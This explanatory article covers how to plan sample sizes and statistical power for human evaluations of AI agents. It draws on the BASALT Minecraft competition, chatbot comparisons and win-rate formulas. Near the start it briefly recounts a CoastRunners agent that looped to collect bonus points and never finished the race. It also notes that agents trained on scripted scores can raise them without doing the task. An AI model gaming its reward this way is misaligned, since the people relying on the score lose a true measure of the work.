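# Statistical power and sample size in human evaluation of AI agents

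## What a human evaluation of agents measures and why repeated studies differ

A human evaluation of AI agents is a study in which people watch an agent at work, or use what it has made, and judge how well it did. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example to play a game, write a program or operate a computer. Researchers use human evaluation when no program can score the work. The outcome is usually a score for each agent or a ranking of several, often based on a few thousand answers or fewer from a few dozen people. A second team running the same study with other people would get different numbers. Researchers plan the sample size by estimating how large that difference is likely to be and how much judging is needed to reduce it to a tolerable size.

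Many agent tasks need no human judge because success is easy to check. A chess program wins or loses, and a software patch passes or fails its tests. Other tasks have no formal definition of success. For *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) asked agents playing the video game Minecraft to "build a new house in the style of the village", in an appropriate spot and without harming the village. A script could count walls and check for a roof, but it could not easily establish whether the house matches its neighbours. An agent trained on the script's score might well learn to raise it without building a better house. Shah, Wild and colleagues recall an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to loop forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race. They considered human judges unavoidable for tasks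 like the Minecraft house, because any other measure would probably need the formal definition that the task lacks. More recent studies still use human judges. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people choose between browser games that coding agents have built, and in *GAMEGO* (2026) six hired experts play such games through to the end before choosing.

### The BASALT protocol

The Minecraft house comes from MineRL BASALT, a competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Its four tasks are to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals beside a village house, and build a village house. The organisers run every submitted agent from a small fixed set of seeds and record each attempt, called an episode. A seed is a number that fixes an episode's starting conditions, here the Minecraft world and the agent's starting location.

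A rater then sees side-by-side videos of two agents doing the same task with the same seed. The rater reads the task description, answers specific questions, such as whether a player created a waterfall, and says which player was better overall or calls a draw. The TrueSkill rating model converts the comparisons into one score per agent and task, with an estimate of that score's uncertainty. The organisers put the four tasks' scores on a common scale and combine them.

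In 2021 a small pool of contractors did the judging. In 2022 the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers screened them. Workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate above 99% and a pass on a Minecraft quiz. They had to justify every answer in writing, and the organisers used these justifications to catch duplicates and irrelevant text. The organisers removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 raters.

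*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper that released these judgements as a dataset, reports that the evaluation took about 273 hours of judging and cost $14,849, or $4.87 per valid comparison. The organisers had expected each answer to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it. Raters needed a little over five minutes, so the intended $15 an hour became nearly $44. The total comes to about $870 for each of the 17 agents in the pool (13 teams, two baselines and two expert humans), compared with the 2021 proposal's estimate of about $100 per submission.

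### What the score estimates

The study shows exactly what 65 people thought of one set of videos, but the organisers want to know which agent would do better in other Minecraft worlds, as judged by other raters. They therefore need to estimate an average over possible episodes and raters, nearly all of which are missing from the data.

In educational testing, this way of thinking is called generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essay marking, treating the tasks and markers as samples from larger universes of possible tasks and markers. For two agents A and B, the corresponding quantity is the win rate, which is the share of decisive comparisons (those that are not draws) that A would win if every rater in the universe judged every episode in it.

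A study has to specify which population of raters its results are meant to represent. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs of language-model answers, and the two groups had opposite preferences on 29.8% of items. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, but the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. Hiring more crowdworkers gives a better estimate of what crowdworkers think, but doesn't move that estimate towards what experts think.

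### Sources of variation

Repeated studies can differ because an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation without human raters. They had agents rewrite the code of a program that predicts late flights, then scored the resulting programs on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44%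 of the time. Some agents are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only some of the time on two.

The seed can affect how well a player does. In recordings of people doing the cave task, Milani and colleagues found one player who reached a cave and finished in under three seconds, and another who fell into a ravine and died in under five. Neither had time to show much skill. Showing raters two videos from the same seed removes the luck that both agents share, such as a cave beside the starting point, but not the luck that favours only one of them. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that had learned to swim, which would presumably benefit from a seed that starts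 beside a lake.

Some raters are severe and give low scores to everything. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. T5 had the highest raw average of the models, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it once the analysis adjusted for each rater's severity and use of the scale. Harsh raters had scored at least one of those two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the result a proof of concept, and many of their estimates rest on few ratings.

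Raters can disagree about an agent because they prefer different styles. On the BASALT house form, raters judge who chose the better location, whose house better matched the village, whose looked better and who seemed more human-like. They then judge who was better overall, and each rater decides how much each of these counts. In the waterfall task, for example, the 2022 agent GoUp made waterfalls at a rate close to the human players', but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. A rater who mainly wants a waterfall will like GoUp more than a rater who mainly wants a good photograph, without either being mistaken.

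Raters do not always repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed only to "about the same", which did not count as agreement. Consistency also depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two texts were, a narrower question than which one they preferred, and found high stability when the same pairs returned after a delay in reversed order.

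### Why severity largely cancels in a side-by-side comparison and taste does not

Suppose that a rater $r$, watching agent A on seed $e$, forms a private score made of separate parts:

$$y_{A} = q_A + s_r + d_e + t_{rA} + h_{eA} + \varepsilon_A$$

Here $q_A$ is the agent's average quality, $s_r$ the rater's leniency (negative for a harsh rater), $d_e$ how easy the seed is for everyone, $t_{rA}$ the rater's taste for agent A, and $h_{eA}$ how well the seed suits agent A in particular. The last term, $\varepsilon_A$, holds the luck of that run and the rater's wobble on the day. The same rater watches agent B on the same seed, and prefers whichever score is higher. Subtracting gives

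$$y_A - y_B = (q_A - q_B) + (t_{rA} - t_{rB}) + (h_{eA} - h_{eB}) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

$s_r$ and $d_e$ cancel because they are the same in both scores. Suppose an average rater would give A a 6 and B a 5. A harsh rater who takes two points off everything gives 4 and 3, and still prefers A. A rater who likes B's tidy building and adds a point and a half for it gives 6 and 6.5, and prefers B. That rater will lean towards B every time the pair comes up, so ten more answers barely help unless they come from other people.

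In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams writing proposals with and without AI, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but this didn't distort the comparison between teams because the same four raters scored every team. The raters also differed on the main effect, the advantage of early-stage over late-stage submissions, with estimates from individual raters ranging from 0.24 to 0.72 standard deviations. Some of that range is ordinary noise, but any part that reflects differences in taste does not cancel out, even when every rater scores every submission.

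Side-by-side comparison removes most of the effect of a rater's severity, but some can remain when raters are allowed to call a draw. A severe rater may call two half-finished houses equally bad where a milder one would pick the better one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators called ties in 0% to 25.7% of side-by-side comparisons. They differed more when rating items separately, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and use of the two extreme scores ranging from 10% to 81%. Draws are also common in BASALT, where they made up 28% to 44% of the 2022 answers, depending on the task.

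### The statistical terms in one example

Suppose agent A's true win rate against agent B is 60%, though the team running the study doesn't know this. The effect size is how large the true difference is, here 10 percentage points above the 50% of an even match. The team collects 100 decisive comparisons, each from a different rater on a different episode, and A wins 58 of them.

The standard error is the typical distance between the result of such a study and the true value. For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here gives $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / 100} \approx 0.049$, or about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 58%, from 48% to 68%. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true win rate. This interval does contain it, but it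 also contains 50%, so the team cannot rule out an even match and reports no clear difference. That is a false negative, because A really is better. A false positive is the opposite error, in which a team reports a difference between two equally good agents.

If the team announces a difference whenever the interval leaves out 50%, A needs at least 60 wins in 100 (or B does). Two equal agents would produce such a result 5.7% of the time, which is the false positive rate. With a true win rate of 60%, A gets there 54% of the time. That 54% is the study's statistical power: the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. The other 46% is the false negative rate. (An exact binomial test is a little stricter. It asks for 61 wins, which lowers the false positive rate to 3.5% and the power to 46%.)

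A study with 100 comparisons, which would cost $487 at the 2022 BASALT price before allowing for draws, has little better than a 50% chance of detecting a 60% win rate. If two teams each ran this study with the same agents and the same care, about half the time one would report a difference and the other would not. The BASALT organisers similarly thought a rerun might well reorder the top three in their 2021 results.

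The example also assumes 100 independent comparisons, which most real studies don't have. In BASALT 2022, around ten raters gave more than 100 answers each, and every task had only ten or eleven seeds. One rater's taste or awkward terrain in one seed therefore affects many comparisons, and the simple formula will usually give a standard error that is too small.

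## Calculating how many comparisons two agents need

A team comparing two agents can work out how many comparisons it needs before it hires any raters. The steps are:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team might, for example, plan to replace agent B with agent A only if A would win at least 60% of decisive comparisons.
2. Set the false positive rate and the power, usually 5% and 80%.
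3. Compute the number of decisive comparisons. In this example it is 194.
4. Divide by the share of answers that will be both valid and decisive. If 44% of valid answers are draws and the team discards 12% of all answers, it has to collect about 394.

These numbers assume independent comparisons, so a study that reuses its raters and seeds needs more.

### The formula for a win rate

If the agents are equally good, A's observed win rate over $n$ comparisons has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. The team announces a difference when the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which gives a false positive rate of about 5%.

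Now suppose that A's true win rate is $p$, somewhere above 50%. Observed rates then centre on $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, the threshold for announcing a difference therefore has to sit at that point, and the gap between 50% and $p$ has to hold both distances:

$$p - 0.5 = z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

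Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $1-\beta$ the power, so the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\times 0.5 + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the same formula for any reference value. With a reference value of 50% and $p$ = 60%, the formula gives $((0.98 + 0.41)/0.1)^2$, or 194 comparisons after rounding up.

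| True win rate | Decisive comparisons, 80% power | Decisive comparisons, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 75% | 29 | 38 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons, because the standard error must also halve and it shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a shorter version of the formula that replaces $p(1-p)$ with 0.25. If $\delta$ is the gap $p - 0.5$, this version gives $2.63/\delta^2$ comparisons at 90% power and just under $2/\delta^2$ at 80%. For a gap of ten points, 80% power therefore takes about $2/0.01 = 200$ comparisons.

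Published calculations agree with the table. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges, calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) considered a population in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time.

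The 5% false positive rate and 80% power are conventions, and a team can change them if one kind of error would be more harmful than the other. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% raises the number of comparisons needed from 194 to 290. A one-sided test, which tests only whether A is better, lowers it to 153, but rarely suits a comparison of two agents because the team can't then conclude that B is better.

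### When to use an exact calculation

The formula treats the number of wins as continuous, although it can only be a whole number. This makes little difference with hundreds of comparisons but a considerable one with thirty. For the 29 comparisons in the table's last row, the approximate test finds a significant difference at 20 wins. If the two agents were equal, one of them would still win at least 20 comparisons 6.1% of the time. An exact binomial test requires 21 wins to keep the false positive rate below 5%, and its power is then 71%, well short of 80%. With 30 comparisons, the threshold is still 21 wins and the power is 80%.

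NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, recommends the exact method unless the expected numbers of successes and failures both exceed about five. That rule is too lax for a test against 50%, where it would allow the approximate method for anything above ten comparisons. An exact calculation takes seconds in any statistics package and is sensible for any study with fewer than about 100 decisive comparisons. In larger studies the correction is small. For example, a 60% win rate needs 199 comparisons instead of 194. NIST also mentions a correction that can be done by hand, adding $1/\delta$ to the result, which gives 204 for a 60% win rate and 33 for 75%.

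Card and colleagues recommend simulation for designs that have no convenient formula. The planner writes a program that generates artificial answers with an assumed win rate, runs the intended test on them and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs that find the difference in the right direction. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used this method for 24 transcription systems with 30 comparisons per rater, and defined power as the probability of recovering the ranking. The smallest number of raters tried that reached 90% power was 80, and the study ended up with 106.

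### Separate yes/no judgements

Sometimes raters judge one episode at a time, for example by saying whether the agent made a waterfall. Each agent then has its own success rate with its own sampling error. For success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ with average $\bar{p}$, the number of episodes per agent is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}}{p_A-p_B}\right)^2$$

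Telling 60% from 50% takes 388 episodes per agent, or 776 judgements.

That is four times the 194 comparisons needed for a 60% win rate, but a 10-point gap in success rates is a smaller difference than a 60% win rate. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, independently, and the team pairs up their episodes. A alone succeeds in 30% of pairs, B alone succeeds in 20%, and the other half are draws because both succeed or both fail. A therefore wins 60% of the decisive pairs, and the team needs 388 pairs, as before, to get 194 decisive ones.

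Pairing reduces the number of comparisons needed when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same seeds. If A alone succeeds in 20% of pairs and B alone in 10%, the success rates can still be 60% and 50%, but A now wins two thirds of the decisive pairs, and about 230 pairs are enough. Card and colleagues give a similar example of two language models that agree on 90% of test questions. The better model alone is right on 6% of the questions and the other alone on 4%, so the better model is two points more accurate and again wins 60% of the decisive questions. A test of 500 questions contains only about 50 decisive ones and has 25% power. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%.

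An evaluation needs far fewer observations when each one is an average over a whole benchmark, because most of the luck on individual tasks averages out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent can detect a two-point improvement in a benchmark score with 80% power, and fifteen runs with 95%. These figures are consistent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. The calculation accounts for variation between repeat runs on the same tasks, but not for variation from the choice of tasks.

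### Draws and discarded answers

A draw contains no information about which agent is better, so a study with many draws has to collect more answers. If $d$ is the share of draws among valid answers and $x$ the share of answers that the team will discard, the number to collect is

$$N = \frac{n}{(1-d)(1-x)}$$

Milani and colleagues report that 80% of answers in BASALT were draws in 2021. In 2022, the draw rate was 28% for the cave task, 31% for the waterfall and 44% for both the animal pen and the house. The next table uses draw rates of 28%, 44% and 80%, before any allowance for discarded answers.

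| True win rate | Decisive comparisons | Total at 28% draws | Total at 44% draws | Total at 80% draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,088 | 1,398 | 3,915 |
| 60% | 194 | 269 | 346 | 970 |
| 65% | 85 | 118 | 152 | 425 |
| 75% | 29 | 40 | 52 | 145 |

On the house task, Milani and colleagues' raters took a little over six minutes per answer, so comparing just one pair of agents 346 times would take 36 hours of judging and cost about $1,700 at the 2022 price. The 17 agents of 2022 form 136 pairs, and the 1,914 decisive answers average between three and four per pair on each task. The organisers could rank the agents from so few answers only because a rating model also uses indirect evidence from shared opponents.

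The allowance for discarded answers should be a share of answers, because rejecting one rater can remove many answers. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, a method for comparing chatbots, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) removed all answers from any worker who failed a control question or never gave a reason for a choice. If 12% of answers are discarded, as in BASALT in 2022, a study needs to collect about 1,100 comparisons to keep the 970.

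#### Dropping draws or counting them as half a win

Suppose A wins 12% of comparisons, B wins 8% and 80% are draws. If the team drops the draws, A's win rate is 60%, which estimates how often A wins when a rater sees a difference. If the team counts each draw as half a win for both sides, A scores 52%, which estimates A's average result over all comparisons. This half-win score is $0.5 + (1-d)(p-0.5)$, where $d$ is the share of draws and $p$ is A's win rate without them, so more draws move the score closer to 50%. Medical statisticians have the same pair of measures for trials that compare patients two at a time. *Success-Odds* (2020) contrasts the win ratio, which ignores draws and would be 12/8 = 1.5 here, with the success odds, which split draws equally and would be 52/48 = 1.08.

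For testing whether A is better at all, the choice makes almost no difference. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) derives a test statistic for paired data that depends only on wins $W$ and losses $L$:

$$Z = \frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}$$

With 58 wins and 42 losses, $Z$ is 1.6 whether there were no draws or 400. But counting or excluding draws greatly changes how large the difference appears. "A wins 60%" sounds like a clear improvement, even if four in five comparisons are draws and a user who switched from B to A would notice no difference in those cases. Publishing the shares of wins, draws and losses lets readers compute either measure.

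Putting the half-win score into the formula for win rates gives too large a sample. For a score of 52%, the formula gives about 4,900 comparisons, five times too many, because it assumes that every answer is a full win or a full loss. Here 80% of the answers are draws scored as one half, so the scores vary much less. With the correct variance, the half-win calculation needs about 980 comparisons in total, close to the 970 needed when draws are dropped. Lee seems to make this mistake when checking the effect of draws on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Counting draws as half-votes lowers one estimated margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points and raises the number of judgements needed from 186 to 300. Squaring the ratio of the margins gives almost exactly that increase, with no allowance for the smaller variance.

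#### Removing the draw option

Li and colleagues gave their raters no draw option, so every answer is decisive. If raters who would have chosen a draw guess at random, their guesses dilute the real preferences. With 44% of raters guessing, a 60% win rate falls to 55.6%, and the study needs about 620 comparisons instead of 346 with draws allowed. If the same raters have faint but real preferences, forcing a choice recovers information that a draw would have hidden. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" option controversial and advises users of its software against it because the software cannot model ties.

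#### Predicting the draw rate

*The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that a wrong guess about ties can badly misstate a study's power, especially in a small study. The draw rate is hard to predict from how close the agents are. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely when a language model rated the question as very easy or as having an objective answer, but they were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Four rating systems also predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws. However, in 34 heavily compared pairs from Chatbot Arena, Lee found a median draw rate of 21% among closely matched pairs, against 11% overall. Lee's much lower draw rate suggests that the two studies counted different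 answers as draws.

Many draws in BASALT probably came from tasks that were too hard. Shah and colleagues saw little progress on the house task in 2021, and a rater has little basis for preferring one agent when both fail to build a house. The change of raters between 2021 and 2022 may also have contributed to the fall from 80%, but the agents improved too, so it is unclear how much each change explains. The safest source for a draw rate is a pilot with the same agents, tasks and kind of rater.

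### Where the effect size comes from

The number of comparisons depends most on the assumed difference between the agents, which the team has to supply. It is best to base this difference on the decision the study will inform. If A costs more to run than B, the team can ask how often A would have to win to be worth the extra money, and plan for that win rate. If the true difference is smaller, the study will probably miss it, but the team has already decided that it would not act on a smaller difference.

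Some studies start with the number of comparisons they can collect and calculate the smallest win rate they could reliably detect. *SFT-TA* (2025), which tested AI agents that sort text into themes, had 100 paired outputs and calculated that it could reliably detect a 70% win rate. It then required an observed win rate above 70% before declaring a reliable gain over the human baseline. An agent with a true win rate of 60% would nearly always fail this test, even if the improvement were useful. An agent with a true win rate of 70% would fail about half the time, because about half of its observed results would be at or below 70%.

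#### Pilots

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements and putting the observed margin $\delta$ into $2.63/\delta^2$ to get the sample size for the main study. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so the main study needs about 731. But a pilot this small barely narrows the required sample size, because the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, about 66 comparisons would be enough, while at 50% there would be no difference to detect.

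Errors in the pilot estimate can make the main study much too small or much too large. Suppose that A's true win rate is 60%, which by this rule needs 263 comparisons. In 24% of pilots of 50, A wins 33 or more, and the rule then gives a sample size of at most 103. A study of 103 has about 53% power instead of the intended 90%. In another 22% of pilots, A wins between 23 and 27, and the rule gives more than 1,600 comparisons, or no sample size at all if the pilot is tied. Teams are more likely to go ahead after an encouraging pilot, so the main studies that are run will tend to be too small.

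Lee describes pilots as a way to screen for hopeless comparisons, and a pilot can do that if the difference is very large or the budget very small. A pilot is much better at estimating the other inputs, such as the draw rate. If 44% of 50 pilot answers are draws, the 95% interval for the draw rate is about 30% to 58%, so a planner can budget for between about 280 and 460 comparisons to get 194 decisive ones.

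Calculating power after the main study from its own observed win rate doesn't help either, because the result only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues point out.

#### Earlier studies

Teams can use past results to estimate how large a difference to expect. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and human speakers on how engaging they were. The top-ranked speaker had a 67% win rate against the bottom-ranked one, but win rates between neighbours in the ranking were only 50% to 57%, with a median of 53%. Detecting a 53% win rate takes nearly 2,200 decisive comparisons. A team can therefore plan for a large difference when testing whether its agent beats a weak baseline, but should expect a small one when trying to separate first place from second.

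Lee's figures support the same conclusion. In BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them, 27 of 66 model pairs had observed win rates within ten points of 50%. Some of these estimates are based on as few as ten judgements. Lee also found that a fixed set of selected questions produced fewer close results than users' own questions, so a difference found in one kind of study may not hold in the other. Published differences also tend to be too large when they come from small studies that reported only successes.

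Since every source is uncertain, Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of differences. For example, with 346 comparisons and 44% draws, a BASALT-style study has 80% power to detect a 60% win rate but about 29% power to detect a 55% win rate.

### Planning for interval width or equivalence

A team may want to know how good A is relative to B without testing any particular difference. It can then choose the width of the confidence interval. For a 95% interval that extends $w$ either side of the estimate, the number of decisive comparisons is at most

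$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{w^2}$$

This gives 97 comparisons for ten points either side, 385 for five and 1,068 for three. As NIVEDI notes, the calculation involves no alternative hypothesis and no power. Ninety-seven comparisons are too few to reliably detect a true win rate of 60%, because the observed rate will fall below 60% about half the time, and the interval will then usually include 50%.

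A team that wants to replace an expensive agent with a cheaper one might need to show that the two are about equally good, which requires a different plan. Failing to find a difference is little evidence that they are equal, since a study of ten comparisons will nearly always fail to find one. The team has to decide in advance which win rates count as equivalent, for example those between 45% and 55%. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject win rates of 45% or less and one to reject 55% or more, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. The SAS manual page *Analyses in the ONESAMPLEFREQ Statement* describes exact and approximate power calculations for this test.

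If the agents really are equal, the approximate number for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the distance from 50% to either end of the range. A range of 45% to 55% takes 857 decisive comparisons, and 40% to 60% takes 215. The requirement grows quickly if the agents are slightly unequal. With a true win rate of 52%, the study has to tell 52% from 55%, and the 857 becomes about 1,700.

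Draws affect equivalence tests far more than tests for a difference. At an 80% draw rate, a team needs nearly 4,300 comparisons to get 857 decisive ones. If the team instead defines equivalence as a half-win score between 45% and 55%, about 170 comparisons are enough, because draws count as evidence that the agents are alike. The two definitions can give different results for the same pair. An agent that wins 12%, loses 8% and draws 80% is equivalent by its half-win score of 52%, but clearly better by its win rate of 60%, which excludes draws. The team therefore has to choose how to treat draws before it sees the data. For replacing an expensive agent, the half-win score is usually more relevant, provided the draws are between two acceptable results and not two failures.

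## Choosing the question put to raters and the episodes they see

The sample-size table treats the win rate as fixed, but it depends partly on what a team asks its raters and what it shows them. Suppose raters prefer agent A 60% of the time when the question is vague and 70% when it is clear. For 80% power, the team needs 194 decisive comparisons with the vague question and 47 with the clear one. A format that raises the win rate may also take longer per judgement, so the fairest way to compare formats is by the hours of work they need.

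### Five ways of judging the same chatbots

A detailed comparison of formats comes from older dialogue agents. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) paired BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three close relatives. One relative had no minimum reply length (the length pair), one had only 90 million parameters (the size pair), and one had no fine-tuning on dialogue (the fine-tuning pair). Crowdworkers judged each pair by five methods:

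- Replies side by side: the worker sees a reply from each model at every turn and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply.
- Conversations side by side: the worker reads two finished conversations between a person and a model, and picks the better speaker. This is the ACUTE-EVAL method.
- Self-chats side by side: the same, except that each model has been talking to itself.
- Single replies: the worker talks to one model and marks each reply as good or not.
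- Single conversations: the same worker rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

The table shows how often BlenderBot won when workers were asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. When workers compared replies side by side, the model that won more turns won the conversation. For the two single-model methods, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of both models at random and counted how often BlenderBot's rating was higher.

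| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies side by side | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Conversations side by side | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Self-chats side by side | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single conversations | 58% | 60% | 71% |

A different method did best on each pair. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are easy to see when two whole conversations are side by side, and that a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation.

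Only some of these gaps are larger than sampling error. The 93% and 70% on the fine-tuning pair clearly differ. But the 74% on the length pair comes from about 38 conversations and has a standard error of about seven points, so it can't be distinguished from 77%. On the size pair, the average ratings of single conversations were 4.19 and 3.97, from about 68 conversations per model, a gap of only about 1.3 standard errors. The figures for judging single replies or replies side by side are also somewhat inflated, because Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns after seeing that this raised BlenderBot's results. BlenderBot had won only 26% of first turns against its smaller version, perhaps because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

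For each pair of models and each question, the study collected an average of 231 choices between replies in 5.7 hours of work, and 324 choices between finished conversations in 6.0 hours. Rating models one at a time took 4.4 hours per model and produced an average of 411 reply ratings and 68 final ratings from the same conversations. A conversation in which raters compared replies side by side took about nine minutes, while a choice between two finished conversations took just over one minute.

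Smith and colleagues estimated how many hours each method needs to reach a significant result and found roughly the same pattern as in the win rates. The methods look closer on the fine-tuning pair in a calculation for 80% power that excludes the time to train workers. At a 93% win rate, comparing replies side by side takes nine conversations, or about 1.3 hours, while self-chats, at 66%, take 75 comparisons, or about 1.4 hours. On the length pair, comparing replies side by side takes about 32 conversations and nearly five hours, while self-chats take 17 comparisons and about 20 minutes. On the size pair, self-chats would take about 15 hours.

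#### Drift from day to day

Ratings of single models depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues therefore ran all four models at the same time. If a team rates a new agent today and compares the result with last month's average for an old one, the difference may just reflect a change of raters. Side-by-side choices largely avoid this problem, since the same person judges both agents.

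### Why several turns are not independent evidence

The calculation above counts each conversation once, but Smith and colleagues treat every turn as a separate trial when they estimate the time needed. BlenderBot won 82% of turns on the fine-tuning pair, so by their method 17 turns would be enough. A team could collect those from four conversations in about half an hour.

But turns from one conversation share a rater and a topic. A worker who dislikes long replies will probably dislike them at every turn. The worker's choices also shape the rest of the conversation, because it continues from the chosen reply. If $m$ judgements from one conversation have an average correlation of $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their mean is

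$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+(m-1)\rho\right)$$

The term in brackets is the design effect. With five turns and a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.2, so the five turns give about as much information as 2.3 independent judgements.

The study's data give a rough estimate of the real design effect. Smith and colleagues split the ratings into 45-minute blocks of about 25 usable turns each. If turns were independent, the win rate on the fine-tuning pair would vary between blocks with a standard deviation of about eight points. The observed standard deviation was 11 points, so the variance was about twice what independence would produce. The other two pairs showed no clear excess. This is weak evidence about any particular correlation, because there were few blocks and a change of workers between them would also add variation.

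A rater's answers to several questions about the same episode are not independent. Milani and colleagues collected 27,905 comparison points with the 2022 BASALT forms, but these came from only 3,049 pairs of videos. Models for clustered data can account for this dependence.

### Judging steps, requirements or whole episodes

In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had five annotators read logs of tool-using agents making 96 attempts at 12 computer tasks. The annotators rated the overall progress of each attempt, compared attempts at the same task, and judged whether some of the attempts met individual requirements on a checklist. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.466 for overall progress and 1.00 for individual requirements. But only 12 requirements had two raters, and raters who disagreed on one requirement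 in ten would still agree on all 12 about 28% of the time.

In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, agreement on individual requirements varied less from annotator to annotator (0.67 to 0.72) than agreement on whole tasks (0.64 to 0.92), but it was not generally higher.

High agreement doesn't guarantee high power. If both agents meet a requirement every time, raters will agree perfectly, but their ratings won't show which agent is better. Low agreement can be tolerable when there are many judgements. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), agreement between raters scoring the coherence of summaries was only 0.22, but the reliability between two halves of the data was 0.96 because the noise in individual scores averaged out.

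Collecting more judgements can't make up for information the raters don't have. Qin and colleagues' annotators gave an average of 8.86 out of 10 to attempts that passed the official tests and 7.88 to attempts that failed. The logs did not always show the final state of the files, so a failed attempt could look almost as good as a successful one. A team could fix this by letting raters open the finished file.

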